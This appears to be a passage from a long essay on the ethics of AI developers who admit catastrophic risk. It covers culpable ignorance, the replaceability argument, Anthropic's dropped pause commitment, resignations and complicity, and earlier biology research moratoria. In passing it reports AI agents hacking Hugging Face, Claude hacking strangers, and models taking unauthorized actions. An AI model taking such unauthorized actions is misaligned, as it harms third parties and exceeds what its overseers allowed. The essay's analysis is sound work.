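Some of this evidence is weak. Altman's remark is eleven years old and sounds like a joke, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had mentioned only "safety concerns" and the need to keep control of superintelligence. The evidence about Anthropic is better, because the company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Prospectuses tend to list everything that could go wrong, since investors can sue over a risk that the company left out. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) also quotes the warning as covering only AI that is not "developed and deployed responsibly", and Anthropic thinks that it develops AI responsibly. Still, the warning shows that the company has considered the danger.

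### Whether denial is an excuse

A rule against recklessness still seems to reward denial. If two companies build the same system on the same evidence, and only one company's head admits the danger, then only that company is consciously disregarding a risk. The lawsuit creates a similar incentive, because the plaintiffs would have had less to quote from a company that had kept quiet.

The mathematician W. K. Clifford answered this in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with the story of a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. People have suggested to him that it may not be safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will protect the families aboard, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe, but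 it sinks and he collects the insurance money.

Clifford thought the owner was guilty of those deaths. The owner's sincerity didn't excuse him, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had, and he reached it by stifling his doubts. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, meaning that people can be to blame for what they do in ignorance if they are to blame for the ignorance.

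| What the developer believes | What the evidence supports | How to judge the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 10% risk | Reckless, unless the risk is justified |
| Almost no risk, after avoiding the evidence | 10% risk | Culpably ignorant, like the shipowner |
| Almost no risk, after an honest investigation | 10% risk | Mistaken, and perhaps not to blame |
| 10% risk | Almost no risk | Willing to gamble with lives, but not actually dangerous |

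The law covers some of the cases in the second row. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who cancelled a safety test for fear of the result might fit that description, but most self-deception is less deliberate.

In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) describes doing much the same as the shipowner. For a long time he minimized the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing work he loved. He stopped reasoning this way when ChatGPT came out and he saw how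 far the technology had advanced.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance resulted from an earlier act they knew was wrong, such as deciding not to read a report. Such acts are rare, so if Rosen is right, most people who fool themselves are innocent. That seems too generous to someone who has heard the warnings and dismissed them because they were unwelcome. But it is fair to developers who have studied the arguments and honestly think the risk is tiny, as some forecasters with excellent records do.

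Developers who admit the danger can fool themselves too. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each. Anyone with that much at stake who still puts the chance of extinction at 10% probably didn't reach that estimate out of self-interest. But they also need to believe that continuing is right despite the danger, and money could easily influence that belief.

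So the honest developer seems no worse than the shipowner, and has at least warned everyone else. The two companies in the example ought to face the same demands, because the danger to the public is the same. Courts and legislators could achieve this by basing those demands on the available evidence, whatever the companies' executives say in interviews.

### The claim that someone worse would build it

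Developers most often justify their work with the replaceability argument. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It*, summarizes it in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) as the view that the companies can't stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. Amodei put it more favourably in a September 2026 essay, writing that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is "reckless", and that Anthropic has looked for a middle way.

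The philosopher Bernard Williams examined the same argument in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist in poor health who can't find work and has small children to support. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will advance the research much faster.

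Anyone who judges acts only by their results will tell George to take the job. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George can't treat his deepest convictions as one more item to weigh against what a stranger might do. But Williams didn't think integrity always comes first. In a companion case, a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought he should probably do it. If a cautious company really could save a large part of humanity, its position would be closer to the traveller's than to George's, and refusing to take part would look self-indulgent.

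George's case also differs from Anthropic's in a way that weakens the company's position. George would do good by working slowly, whereas Amodei thinks Anthropic does good by being one of the fastest developers. For George, the equivalent would be having to become the weapons programme's most productive chemist in order to restrain it. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly puts pressure on the others to do the same. He says this pressure is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier.

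Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, addressed a wider set of excuses in a 1975 paper titled *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl and plainly does harm. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that people must count tiny harms as fractions of the whole. A company that contributes a small part of a large shared risk can't treat its part as zero.

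The excuse that someone else would do the same thing is harder to dismiss. If the result would be identical, a person who cares only about results has no objection. But Glover thought people who use this excuse often forget the side effects of joining in, especially the effect on what others then do. In AI, that influence on others may be the most important effect of joining in.

The argument also has a problem when every company uses it. Bengio notes that each American company says it must reach self-improving AI before the others because only it would use the technology morally. These claims can't all be true, so a company that hears the same defence from competitors it considers less responsible has some reason to question how reliable the defence is.

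### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote a form of the replaceability argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 because, it argued, one developer pausing while others moved ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe".

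Under its new policy, Anthropic weighs marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. While Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it promises to hold back a model unless it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to at least match them. It promises very little if it is level with a careless rival, which is when a promise to pause would have required it to give something up.

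The reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one company out of five might do little except remove the most cautious of them. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and outsiders had relied on this one. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about ordinary harms. She described the change as dropping a "veneer of safety", according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

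On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and under human control, and he attached no condition about competitors. Taken literally, this is the unilateral commitment the company had given up nine months earlier. But a speech binds the company even less than the policy did, which had turned out to be easy to change.

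### A worked example

The defence depends on how much risk a cautious company removes and how much it adds. Suppose that without the company, the total risk of catastrophe from AI would be 20%. It enters the market and takes work from careless rivals, which reduces their share of the risk to 12 percentage points, but its own systems add 6 points. The total is now 18%, so the defence appears to work.

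The company itself still causes 6 of those 18 points, or 492 million expected deaths. The usual objection to endangering one group to make another safer doesn't apply here, because the same people bear both risks and each has an 18% chance of dying instead of 20%. Nobody asked for their consent, but it is hard to see why they would refuse. A cautious company that actually lowered everyone's risk would have a good answer to most complaints.

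Now suppose that its entry also makes its rivals hurry, because they have a new competitor to beat, and that this adds 3 points.

| | Rivals' systems | The company's systems | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never enters | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| It enters and rivals don't hurry | 12 | 6 | 18% |
| It enters and rivals hurry | 15 | 6 | 21% |
| It enters, rivals hurry, and it then stops | 23 | 0 | 23% |

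The total risk is 21%, one percentage point higher than if the company had never existed, which means 82 million more expected deaths. The defence fails even though the company is more careful than all its rivals. The company can't dismiss its rivals' decision to hurry as their own fault, because its defence takes credit for the risks it stops them from running. It therefore has to take the blame for the risks it provokes as well.

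The last row assumes that after the company leaves, rivals keep up their new pace and win back all the business they lost. In that case the company should have stayed out, but once it has entered, stopping on its own makes things worse. So a company can help create the situation that justifies it in carrying on. The Model Penal Code deals with a similar problem. It allows people to do harm to prevent a greater harm, but they lose that defence to a charge of recklessness if they recklessly caused the emergency or recklessly misjudged how necessary the harm was. An executive who accepted the replaceability argument mainly because it was convenient would fall under the exception for reckless misjudgement.

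The table also leaves out options. If the company's founders could have brought the total risk down to 15% by spending the same years campaigning for a treaty, 18% would be a poor result. So8res isn't sure what the right choice is for someone who can build superintelligence more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

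### What evidence would settle the numbers

The figures in the example are invented. Researchers could estimate how much the company speeds up its rivals by checking whether those rivals moved up releases or raised their spending after its launches, and lawsuits may eventually reveal emails that explain why. They could estimate how much the company restrains its rivals by checking whether the rivals copied its safeguards and whether a law forced them to. Researchers would also need to know where the company's staff and investors would have gone otherwise, since some of them might have made a rival faster.

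Amodei and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin argued over evidence of this kind in October 2026, in the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints. Calvin listed $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research and an internal report that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered by citing decisions that had been expensive for the company, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information very aggressively, supporting a California safety law and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He called the first group of items on Calvin's list ordinary business. Even if he is right, ordinary business at a leading AI company could be what makes its competitors hurry.

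The 6 points for the company's own systems would be the hardest to estimate. Researchers could compare how often each company's models take serious unauthorized actions, although such incidents are still rare and vary a lot in severity. Anthropic has had no incident as bad as the attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until August 2026, thinks this is partly luck.

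Even good evidence of this sort wouldn't be precise enough, because the defence in the example depends on a two-point difference between two totals, and either total could easily be wrong by five or ten points. If people who impose a deadly risk have to show that they are justified, the developers haven't done so. A critic who says that Anthropic has certainly made the world more dangerous hasn't proved that either.

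### Whether staff should leave

The same argument also applies to an employee deciding whether to stay in a job. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they go on. Benton had already left Anthropic when Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. He objects to the whole industry because competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, and a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

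In his letter of 8 October, Bengio asks everyone who truly puts safety first to leave the leading companies. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". That is a reason to examine his argument as carefully as a company's, though it doesn't make him wrong.

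Others with the same fears have made the opposite choice. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, joined it to reduce the danger, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele, who works on OpenAI's safety team, joined the calls for a slowdown, speaking in a personal capacity. A board member may be able to stop something that a junior researcher usually can't, and Coxon described many former colleagues as having accepted that the race will happen and carried on with their work.

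Replaceability can be a reason to leave as well as to stay. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, four people are needed to lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. A volunteer who is one of the four might claim credit for saving 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to step in, and the volunteer could go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people, the volunteer should obviously go. In the same way, a safety researcher whose successor would be just as good achieves very little by staying, and might achieve much more as one of the few skilled people at an independent evaluator. Only researchers whose successors would be clearly worse can cite replaceability as a reason to stay.

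Resignations have more effect if many people leave together. A company can replace one researcher in a few weeks, but it would struggle to replace five hundred, and investors would notice. Bengio is writing to all of them at once, so "my resignation alone changes nothing" isn't a good answer. However, if only the most worried people respond, the companies will continue with staff who worry less.

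### What philosophers say about complicity

Some philosophers think that people share responsibility for a wrong even if they make no difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied crews who bombed Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm, yet it would be strange if nobody were accountable. Kutz holds that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it. By that standard, a researcher who makes Anthropic's next model more capable is still accountable even if someone else would have done the same work.

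The responsibility of safety researchers is harder to judge. They aim to prevent the harm, but a company may not be able to release a model until they have tested it, so their work also helps the model reach the public. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a former aid worker, and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit and still be right to continue. One of their cases is the refugee camps set up in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where some of the killers controlled the camps and lived off the aid. It was not shameful for the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières to pull out, or for other sections to stay for a time because the refugees needed doctors.

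This seems a better model for safety staff than George, because the aid workers who stayed were doing urgent good that nobody else could do. It also shows that a person who stays has to keep checking whether they are still doing good. Bengio's experience suggests that people are bad at noticing when a reason has stopped applying, as Rotblat's did when Germany gave up its bomb project. An employee could write down in advance what would make them resign, and show it to a friend outside the company who owns no shares in it.

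### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

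The charge mainly concerns Anthropic's belief in the danger. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because it presents itself as the safe one. This again has the odd result that a company that had never mentioned the danger would have escaped the statement. Part of the accusation still holds, though. If customers and recruits choose Anthropic because they think it will stop when things get dangerous, and it has quietly given itself permission not to, it has misled them, which is a separate wrong. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, when Coxon resigned, the company was still saying that its scaling policy set out when to slow development.

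The list of signatories is weaker evidence about the danger than it may appear. It includes the philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and Niko Kolodny, as well as Kutz, and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed too. They presumably don't put the chance of extinction at 10%, and must object to something else, such as one company gaining so much power. A thousand signatures are good evidence that people with very different views distrust Anthropic, but not that its rivals are safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, did compare the companies, telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the one most likely "to get everyone killed".

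In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson responded to the company's critics in general, saying that Anthropic has tried to prove that careful development can be profitable and to get its rivals to compete on safety, and that it hasn't abandoned that aim. This is the hopeful form of the replaceability defence, and it doesn't address the dropped promise. Amodei's pledge on the day of the share offering comes closer, but the public can't enforce it. The trust that appoints four of the company's seven directors offers limited protection because, as NPR explains, the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could dissolve it.

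### Duties short of stopping

Even if a developer isn't obliged to stop, its belief in the danger may give it duties to the public. The simplest is to disclose the risks. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic gave investors more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. But people who never invest face the same danger. Benton wants companies to publish how fast their models are improving and how close the companies are to automating their own research, and to report near misses as well as accidents. He also wants outsiders to verify that companies meet minimum safety standards.

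Disclosure includes answering direct questions. So8res complains that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation. Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that cases of Claude hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that account. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better. People who sincerely expect a catastrophe would normally want legislators to hear about such incidents in the most worrying terms the facts allow.

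Companies that rely on the replaceability argument have a stronger duty than others to support regulation. A company that says it can't stop because others won't implies that it would stop if they did, so it should want a rule that binds everyone. Its lobbying is a fair test of whether it is sincere. Anthropic has done well on part of this test. In June 2026 it called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version of the California law than the one that passed. But the bill it drafted for Congress in the autumn would have overridden many state laws, and Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Benton points out that companies could currently face antitrust claims if they agreed to slow down together. This gives them one real excuse for delay, and asking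 Congress to remove that obstacle would be an easy way to show good faith.

The last duty is to pay for the harm. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. A company that can't pay for the worst outcomes has too little financial reason to avoid them. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts address this by adding punitive damages for smaller accidents, which companies can afford, to account for disasters too large for them to pay for.

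Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and a 1 in 100 chance of a much smaller accident with the same cause. The expected deaths from the disaster are

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100,

or $1 billion at $10 million per life. A court that will see the smaller accident only once in a hundred such releases would have to charge

$1 billion / 0.01 = $100 billion

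each time for the company to bear the full expected cost. A company worth over $1 trillion could pay that, and would think hard before a release that might cost it so much. The court would need to estimate the odds of the larger disaster, which experts can't agree on, so the awards would be rough at best. But a company that has published its own estimate would be in a poor position to complain if the court used it.

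## What earlier halts to research achieved

Biologists have several times agreed to halt research together, and governments have sometimes made them stop. The replaceability argument leaves out such halts because it assumes that anyone who stops will stop alone. The biologists' record is some of the best evidence on whether a halt to AI research could hold.

### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague warned him that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put the work off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked everyone else to wait too. Two of them, Stanley Cohen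 and Herbert Boyer, had helped carry out the first cloning experiment, so they were giving up their lead.

The scientists asked for only a limited halt. According to Time's *Doomsday*, it covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. It was also short, because they wanted a conference to decide what should happen next. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 and concluded, despite some loud dissent, that the work could resume under strict rules.

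The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. Riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers, which at the strictest level included airlocks and showers on leaving. Many also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

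Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the moratorium. He organised it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but no breach from those seven months seems to have come to light. In 1977, however, researchers at the University of California broke the later rules by putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the experiment created no hazard, and that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar work. Insulin was an obvious commercial product, and breaking the rules may have saved time.

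The halt delayed research only briefly, but the political argument it started was much more painful. Distillations quotes James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". In 1977 Berg told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He later changed his mind, and in 2004 credited the scientists' openness with winning the public's trust and avoiding restrictive laws.

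The danger from recombinant DNA research turned out to be tiny or absent. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. So critics of AI who cite Asilomar are citing a halt that probably prevented no disaster. That doesn't make the halt a mistake, since nobody could have known this in 1974. The conference had little data and didn't settle whether the work was safe. Biologists learned that it was by doing it for years behind barriers and gradually loosening the rules. This approach was reasonable because the first accident would probably have been small.

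### Experiments that make germs more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to suspend such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The funding halt stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten.

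The experts disagreed wildly about the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleague Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that one laboratory doing such work for a year had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, that comes to between

0.001 × 2 million = 2,000 and 0.001 × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million

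expected deaths per laboratory each year. Fouchier replied that his own work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. This is the kind of figure that Ord and colleagues distrust. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier's calculation was flawed, and Lipsitch's lowest estimate was right in that case, the yearly risk would be one in 10 million, about 3,300 times Fouchier's figure.

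The government lifted the pause in December 2017 without settling that dispute. It had instead created a process for reviewing risky grants, and it soon used this to approve new flu experiments by both teams. The pause had also been hard to apply. It depended on what an experiment was expected to do, which left a lot to the judgement of the people who wanted to do it. In 2016 the NIH decided that a coronavirus project carried out partly in Wuhan fell outside the pause, on condition that the researchers report any altered virus that grew much better than the original. The NIH said in 2021 that they had failed to report promptly a virus that made mice sicker, but added that the project's viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.

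It is still unclear whether the fear was sound. The origin of COVID-19 is disputed. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to one from the 1950s, and most scientists who have studied it suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Research has therefore probably caused one pandemic already, although not by making a virus more dangerous.

In May 2025 the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered a new halt, on the grounds that unrestricted work of this kind could cause "widespread mortality". At the signing, the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the public could now "say 'no, don't take this risk'" (Reason, 2025). Officials had 120 days to replace the existing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*,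 but they took more than 14 months.

The result was the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must review borderline projects, and offenders can lose federal money for up to five years. But the policy doesn't stop companies that pay for their own experiments, and according to a footnote, stopping them would take further legislation.

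Scientists still disagree about what the policy forbids. Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy's broad definitions will block research the country needs to fight infectious disease.

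### The edited babies

By the mid-2010s, CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made it possible to give human embryos changes that their descendants would inherit. UN News (2015) reported that a panel of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, wanted governments to hold off on such changes until after a wider public debate. Two months later, an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. But the summit avoided the word "moratorium", and nobody had the job of enforcing its advice.

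In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent fathers from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to risk for almost no benefit. A Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

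Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans and hadn't raised a public alarm. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974 and chaired the summit where He spoke, called the episode a failure of self-regulation. The editing tool was cheap, many fertility clinics had the other skills required, and a scientist could expect to become famous by going first. The work became public quickly because He wanted that fame, and someone who wanted only the babies could have kept it secret.

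The breach seems to have made the restraint stronger. In 2019, Berg and 17 others called for a worldwide moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. They didn't get it, but China made it a crime to implant edited embryos, many other countries already had bans, and no rush of imitators followed. Private money could weaken this restraint. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

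### Mirror bacteria

The halt most like the one critics want for superintelligence concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things almost always use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, most antibiotics wouldn't work on it, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not attack it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it from the environment.

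In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been trying to make one. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019. Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror cells had stopped. They oppose making even a version that could survive only in the laboratory, because someone with moderate training could remove the safeguards.

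Researchers gave up fairly little by stopping work on mirror bacteria. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few benefits in the bacteria beyond scientific curiosity. Their main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists may be able to make enough of these molecules without the bacteria. Mirror life is also still 10 to 30 years away, according to Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

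Formal agreement has come more slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a German government safety committee backed the warning's main findings. Nearly 100 people signed a statement against mirror life after a new meeting at Asilomar in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but in February 2026 Ireland found no sign of one. The American policy of July 2026 does count creating mirror organisms as dangerous research, so no federal agency may fund it.

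The remaining dispute is over how early to stop. Many biologists regard the mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery that builds proteins in a cell, as the crucial step. It could make useful molecules but could also bring a living mirror cell much closer. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that at a workshop in September 2025, one speaker suggested the ribosome as a red line, while another thought it was too early to choose any measures for reducing the risk.

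Some experts doubt the danger itself. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington says he expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. They may be right, and researchers can partly find out without making mirror bacteria, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

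### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Joining was easier for countries that had other ways to defend themselves. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

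The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at supposedly civilian institutes. Some bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics, one of the things Berg's letter had asked biologists not to do. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Russia admitted a military cause only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

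The convention has no inspectors, and an article reposted by Portside warns that without enforcement it could leave the world unprepared. Even inspectors would struggle to identify a weapons laboratory, which may look much like a medical one, because a fermenter can grow anthrax or vaccine and the convention allows research for peaceful and protective purposes. Most of the nearly 190 member countries have probably kept their promise, perhaps because germs make unreliable weapons, but a country that wanted them could cheat for almost twenty years.

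### Why some halts held

| Halt | Who could do the work | What they gave up | Would a breach show? | Substitute | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | A small group of laboratories | Some months of research | Probably, on publication | Lower-risk experiments | A conference within a year |
| Risky virus research, 2014 | A few laboratories with federal grants | Grants and publications | Only if the researchers reported it | Work on weakened viruses | A new review process |
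| Edited babies, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Fame, and perhaps later profit | Only if someone announced or tested it | Screening embryos | Broad social agreement |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | A scientific ambition | Unclear | Chemical synthesis | Good evidence of safety |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Any country with a microbiology industry | A possible military advantage | Rarely | Other weapons | No planned end |

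Halts held best when a small number of people had to give up something they could do without. The gene splicers delayed their work by a few months, and the mirror biologists gave up a project that most of them had come to see as both pointless and dangerous. Having a substitute helps, but He Jiankui edited human embryos even though most couples at risk of passing on a disease could already have their embryos screened.

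A clear end also seems to make a halt easier to accept. Berg's colleagues knew when they would meet, but nobody can say when society will have "broadly agreed" about edited babies. Still, an end date can't be essential, because the ban on biological weapons doesn't have one and most countries appear to respect it.

Visibility probably matters most when someone has a strong reason to cheat. The Soviet government had such a reason and could hide what it was doing. The gene splicers would have gained little from secret experiments, because biologists build their careers by publishing.

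### The halts nobody remembers

Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and they aren't a fair sample. People remember Asilomar because it worked and He Jiankui because he went to prison. Suppose scientists had called for 20 halts, of which five held, three failed spectacularly and 12 were ignored. Someone who remembered only the eight famous ones would think halts succeed 63% of the time, when the true figure was 25%.

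Time mentions a less famous attempt from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing on atomic fission so that Germany wouldn't learn from the results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American journals began holding back papers in 1940, but even when researchers comply, a halt can show a rival what is worth working on. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the best-known people in the field had stopped publishing, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

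A halt may also only appear to have succeeded. If the Sverdlovsk plant had never leaked and nobody had defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like the best proof that countries will give up a dangerous technology. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, people may never learn whether the 38 scientists prevented a catastrophe or gave up harmless research.

### Whether anyone may stop research

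Many scientists who would accept restrictions on how research is used still object to halting the research itself. The biologist Lewis Wolpert argued that reliable scientific knowledge has no moral value of its own, and that danger and ethics enter only when people apply it. On this view, society should regulate the bomb rather than the physics behind it. Baltimore made a more practical argument in 1978, four years after signing Berg's letter. He thought that attempts to steer basic science away from particular subjects would reflect the politics of whoever was in charge, and would disrupt research in general more than they prevented any specific harm.

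Baltimore's argument is serious because governments have suppressed true ideas far more often than they have prevented scientific catastrophes, and nobody can predict where a line of research will lead. Defenders of experiments on dangerous viruses add that the knowledge may save lives. Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research* gives their case that viruses constantly adapt to humans in nature, and that controlled experiments can help scientists anticipate the changes.

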